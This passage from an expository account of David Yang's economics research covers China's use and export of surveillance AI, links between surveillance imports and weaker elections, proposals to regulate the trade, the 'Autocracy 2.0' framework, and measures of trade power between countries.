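Yang's two reasons for treating AI as an exception don't apply equally to language models, the technology behind chatbots. The first reason, that AI helps a regime control people, probably applies to them. Weber (2025) reports in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that language models can let Chinese police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a city-management system whose AI agents can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, though people still approve the important ones. Weber also describes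 how much the regime still depends on people, quoting the political scientist Minxin Pei, who considers China's millions of informers more important for suppressing dissent than cameras or AI.

The second reason, that the state holds data firms cannot get elsewhere, is less convincing for language models. Police video is hard to replace, but language models learn largely from text, much of which is public. Beraja and colleagues suggest that their mechanism might also apply to satellite and health data, which governments also collect on a large scale. The Chinese state can still give language model developers money, as its venture capital funds do for AI firms in general, but a democracy can do that too.

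The two main papers compare Chinese firms with one another and Chinese prefectures with one another. Neither compares China with a democracy, so they cannot show that autocracies are better at AI. Beraja says in an article from MIT's news office (Dizikes 2023, *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*) that the study does not contradict earlier research linking democracy to faster growth. It identifies one way an autocracy can grow more than it otherwise would.

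Democracies buy surveillance AI too. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of six AI systems. The study's examples include license-plate cameras from a private American company and facial-recognition vans that 13 British police departments use. A firm that serves a democratic government could also learn from that government's data, if the law allows it.

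Among autocracies, Russia is the closest parallel to China. It has used facial recognition for political control, and its firms are among the world's leading producers of the technology. Most other autocracies have no comparable industry, so buying the software would not start the same cycle of innovation at home. They could still import the software from China and use it for political control.

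## Surveillance exports, theories of modern autocracy and public positions

After *AI-tocracy*, Yang and his coauthors turned to the international trade in surveillance AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) released *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* through the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, in January 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It was still a working paper in November 2025, when Andrew Kao's CV listed it as "Resubmission invited" at the *American Economic Review*, meaning the journal had asked for a new version but had not accepted the paper.

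### Who sells surveillance AI, and who buys it

Official trade statistics have no category for AI, so Yang and his co-authors compiled their own list of deals. They started from the sources behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then searched company websites and news coverage. To avoid relying on Carnegie's choice of firms, they added 2,878 surveillance companies from a financial database. Software picked out likely deals, and research assistants checked them.

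In the April 2025 version, Beraja and colleagues count 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. They describe this as trade in facial recognition, but the list is broader and includes a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos, a German firm's security equipment for a bridge in China, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. They know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so they mostly study whether two countries traded at all.

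China made 250 of the deals, more than any other country but only about 15% of the total. The table compares China with the United States, the second-largest exporter, using deals among the world's 100 largest economies.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 238 | 211 |
| Countries supplied | 83 | 57 |
| Tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies, compared with other advanced exports | 22 percentage points | None detectable |
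| More likely to sell to them in years of unrest | Yes | No |

The study's first finding is that China has a comparative advantage in surveillance AI. A count of deals is weak evidence of this, because China exports a great deal of everything. Yang and his coauthors therefore measured how much more likely a country was to export surveillance AI than its exports of other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics, would suggest. By this measure, China's advantage over the rest of the world was about 47 percentage points, after adjusting for the size of the economies and the distance between them. China's figure was well above every other country's, and more than 10 points above that of the United States.

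The second finding is that, relative to its other frontier exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. None of its other frontier exports showed such a tilt. Autocracies and weak democracies here are all countries that score below 7 on Polity, a scale of political systems from −10 to 10 on which China scores −7. China still made roughly as many deals with mature democracies as with all other countries, while American firms made about three-quarters of theirs with mature democracies.

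The tilt does not appear to come from American firms refusing to sell to repressive governments. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) announced restrictions, the first in 2018, but American sales had leaned even more toward mature democracies before then. China's tilt was also present in those earlier years, though it was smaller and less certain. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the tilt either. Yang and his co-authors could not test whether Chinese products work better for political control, or whether Beijing quietly subsidizes the sales.

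The third finding is that these governments buy at times of unrest. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country was about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. No similar rise appeared in the years before or after, in mature democracies, or in imports of American AI. Imports of Chinese weapons followed the same pattern, but Chinese investment in construction did not, so the purchases do not seem to reflect a general increase in business with China.

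The estimate is only borderline significant. The paper describes imports as "following" unrest, but yearly data cannot show whether a government signed a contract before or after that year's protests.

### Surveillance imports and weaker elections

The study's most worrying result, and the hardest to interpret, is that elections deteriorated more in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest. The study compared the quality of elections in 2005–2007 with that around 2020 in 46 autocracies and weak democracies, using an index based on factors such as whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether voting was peaceful. A one-standard-deviation difference in AI imports during high unrest was associated with a drop of 0.5 to 0.7 points on the index, which is large for these countries.

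This does not show that the software damaged the elections. A president determined to stay in power may buy cameras, jail his main opponent and close a newspaper within two years. The cameras and the unfair election would then occur together even if the cameras had never worked. Causation could also run the other way, if a rigged election sets off protests and the government buys AI in response. An economic crisis could produce both the unrest and the crackdown. *AI-tocracy* could use the weather to separate some of these possibilities, but this study has no comparable method. It calls the imports and the decline "joint outcomes" of a regime's move toward greater control.

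Two of their own results support this cautious reading. Elections also deteriorated by about as much in autocracies and weak democracies that had imported American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less precise. If it is right, the decline has more to do with the buyer than with Chinese software in particular. They also found no consistent decline among mature democracies that bought from China.

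They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that had imported a lot of Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had imported little. With so few countries, a gap like that could easily be due to chance.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, comes closer to measuring an effect. They studied technology transfers by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei using synthetic controls, a method that compares each recipient with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match its earlier path. They found that the effect on digital repression depended on a country's existing political institutions. This fits the contrast Yang and his coauthors found between weak and mature democracies.

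### The case for regulating the trade

The group has also written about its AI research for general readers. Kao's website lists a 2021 column, "Autocratic AI dystopias: From science fiction to social science fact", and a 2023 column on the export study. In 2023 Yang reportedly said that solid evidence of AI harming democratic institutions was lacking.

He went further in "China Is Exporting Its AI Surveillance State", an article with Beraja and Yuchtman that Project Syndicate published on July 24, 2024. The three economists call for tighter regulation of trade in AI. In the version the Taipei Times reprinted, they compare surveillance AI to pollution because both harm people outside the deal. A government buying a surveillance system and its seller both expect to gain, but the citizens who lose civil liberties have no say in the price. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and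 it is a standard reason for a government to intervene in a market.

Their second comparison is with goods made by child labor, where the harm occurs before the sale. If a firm trained its software on data that police collected to repress people, a foreign buyer is paying for a product of that repression, even if the buyer uses the software harmlessly.

The article does not propose a particular rule. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman say that regulation could follow existing rules for harmful goods, and that it must leave room for facial recognition's benefits to consumers and firms. In the export study they add that countries would have to commit credibly to enforcing it. They also wrote an article with the same title, *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, for the Newsbrief of the Royal United Services Institute. Its opening is firmer. In the Project Syndicate article, China's integration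 with the developing world "might" work against democracy, while in the Newsbrief it "appears to be doing" so. The evidence supports the weaker wording better.

The comparison with pollution is limited because the harm from a camera system depends on who runs it, while a ton of soot does much the same harm whoever emits it. A tax or a general limit on sales would therefore penalize an airport in a mature democracy along with a secret police force. Controls on weapons and other dual-use goods, which Yang and his coauthors also mention, are a better model because regulators can approve or refuse each buyer. The child-labor comparison raises a problem of proof, since an inspector can visit a factory but cannot easily tell which images trained an algorithm.

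Enforcement would be harder still. China is the largest exporter and has little reason to restrict its own firms, and if only democracies did so, buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers. *A Network Approach to Geopolitics* (Liu, Redding and colleagues, 2026), which Yang coauthored, gives a similar example. American export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment depend on matching restrictions by the Netherlands and Japan, where key suppliers are based. Nobody yet knows how much freedom regulation would protect. If AI imports and unfair elections both result from a ruler's determination to stay in power, a ruler who cannot buy the software may rely more on informers and police, though there is still reason to make repression more expensive.

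### Autocracy 2.0

Yang explains most fully why an autocracy that already has police and prisons would want such software in *China: Autocracy 2.0* (2024), a survey of research on how the Chinese regime has stayed in power. The political scientist Jennifer Lind's 2025 book *Autocracy 2.0* is a separate work.

Yang argues that every autocracy faces two basic problems. One is about incentives, because people can't rely on the promises of a ruler with unlimited power. Suppose a ruler promises not to seize a factory if an entrepreneur builds it. Once the factory is running, the ruler would profit from seizing it, and no court could stop him. The entrepreneur foresees this and doesn't build. Officials promised promotion and citizens promised a share of the wealth have the same reason to doubt the ruler's promises.

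The other problem is a lack of information. Elections, a free press and independent groups show democratic governments what people want. An autocracy that suppresses them loses this information, and its local officials have little reason to report bad news.

What Yang calls Autocracy 1.0 secures obedience through fear and accepts that people will hide what they know. His examples are North Korea, the Soviet Union, and China from 1949 until the late 1970s. Yang attributes China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed an estimated 30 million people, partly to this lack of information.

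In Autocracy 2.0, the regime tries to give people a stake in its survival. It cannot make its promises fully credible without giving up power, but it can make keeping them usually in its own interest. Yang emphasizes that the regime carefully manages scarcity, limiting university places, city residence permits and senior posts but letting people compete for them. A single national exam gives even poor families some hope of advancement. Nearly 90% of urban residents owned property by 2015, so many had reason to fear instability. Local officials competed for promotion mainly by raising economic growth, which discouraged them from robbing the firms that produced it.

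AI companies are a special case in this account because facial recognition helps the regime control unrest. This gives the regime a reason to keep the companies healthy, and investors can count on that. Yang claims that political usefulness protects the companies roughly as property rights would elsewhere.

Autocracy 2.0 also lets more information through. The regime tolerates many small protests, some critical posts and competitive village elections because they reveal local grievances and bad officials. It still stops large protests and those aimed at the central government. The Great Firewall can remain porous because few people look for the news it blocks, as Yang's censorship experiment showed.

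Technology can ease the trade-off between information and control. The messaging service WeChat, for example, can block a message on its servers without the sender knowing. The sender therefore does not learn to be careful and keeps revealing opinions that the state can read. With older forms of censorship, people often noticed the blocking and fell silent.

In September 2024 Yang also wrote that political use had not yet slowed China's progress in facial recognition or large language models. Chinese social media may contain too little text on sensitive subjects to train a language model well, but developers can partly make up for this with Chinese-language text from uncensored platforms such as Facebook and X.

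Some of the chapter's claims go further than the studies behind them. Yang writes that facial recognition helps police arrest organizers, predict where crowds will form and deter people from joining them, but *AI-tocracy* did not establish which of these happened. He also writes that China "dominates" exports of the technology, though its share of recorded deals is 15%.

### A return to fear?

Yang doubts that Autocracy 2.0 is stable, because it depends on growth and on people expecting growth to continue. In surveys between 2004 and 2014, most Chinese respondents said that effort was rewarded. By 2023, respondents were much less likely to say so and more likely to blame the system for a lack of opportunities. Sudden regulation of private tutoring, gaming and other industries has made investors doubt the regime's restraint. An anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 has weakened the link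 between economic results and officials' promotion.

Yang fears that Autocracy 3.0 will resemble Autocracy 1.0, but with much better tools. A regime that can no longer offer prosperity may return to coercion, and the technology it developed in better years would make coercion easier and more thorough. He says recent trends point in this direction, but that China could still take another path.

However, better tools might not solve the old information problem. Cameras can record where people go, but frightened people stop posting what they think, and officials who fear a purge still have reason to falsify their reports. The framework is also hard to test because, as Yang notes, features of 1.0 and 2.0 can coexist, so evidence of either repression or openness can be made to fit it.

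His research with Shaoda Wang, an economist at the University of Chicago, provides firmer evidence on one part of the argument, the role of local officials. China often tries out a policy in a few places before adopting it nationally. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) found that trials since 1980 tended to make policies look better than they were. In an earlier version of the paper, more than 80% of the trials took place in areas more economically developed than average. During trials, local politicians also put in extra effort that other places could not match later. The central government did not fully allow for either bias.

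Even so, giving local officials less freedom seems to have been worse. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Kaicheng Luo, Wang and Yang traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports. They found that local officials had long created and spread many of China's policies, but that policymaking became much more centralized after 2013. Industrial policies imposed from above tended to suit local conditions poorly and did less for industrial growth. Competition between local officials had costs too, because it distorted which policies spread, but Luo and colleagues conclude that the economic costs of centralization have significantly outweighed its benefits. This supports the part of Yang's forecast in which the regime gives up growth for control, though it does not show that the regime will return to rule by fear.

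### Power between countries

Yang's most recent papers are about how governments influence one another. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) formalizes the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 idea that a country gains power over another by becoming hard to replace as a supplier. In 2010, for instance, China stopped exporting critical minerals to Japan during a territorial dispute. Japan bought about 87% of its supply from China and had almost nowhere else to buy them.

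Liu and Yang measure one country's power over another by the difference in how much each relies on the other's exports, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. Suppose country B gets 60% of its medical instruments from country A, while A gets 10% of its own from B. A has an advantage of 50 percentage points in that industry. This counts for more than the same gap in T-shirts, which are easier to replace. A's power over B is the average across all industries.

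Using data from 2001 to 2021, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in this power raised dealings between two governments by an average of 38% the following year. These dealings include threats as well as offers to negotiate, so the increase does not show that the stronger country gets what it wants.

Governments also seem to build up trade power deliberately. Liu and Yang studied close elections that changed a country's government and its relations with other countries. When relations worsened, the other countries increased their trade power over it, mainly by importing less from it.

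In an August 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *When global trade is about more than money*, Yang said that China now had more trade power over the United States than the reverse, unlike in the early 2000s. He said the European Union would have power over China if it acted as one country, but each member alone is in the weaker position. "Medium-sized countries are very much the ones that get bullied," he said. He called the trend worrying because trade organized for power leaves both sides worse off, whereas both can benefit when it is organized for efficiency.

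Trade is only one source of influence between countries, so in the 2026 network paper, Liu and colleagues tried to infer the combined influence from all sources. They compared countries' domestic political characteristics with their votes at the United Nations. Where countries vote more alike than their domestic politics would suggest, they infer that ties between those countries are drawing them together. In their model, the United States has the most autonomy, meaning that its actions most fully reflect changes in its own interests. China has the most control, meaning that changes in its actions affect other countries' actions the most. If China's domestic interests became more like America's, its foreign policy would shift only partly, because its partners would hold it back. Some of those partners, including Syria, North Korea and Iran, would also shift, even though their own interests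 had not changed.
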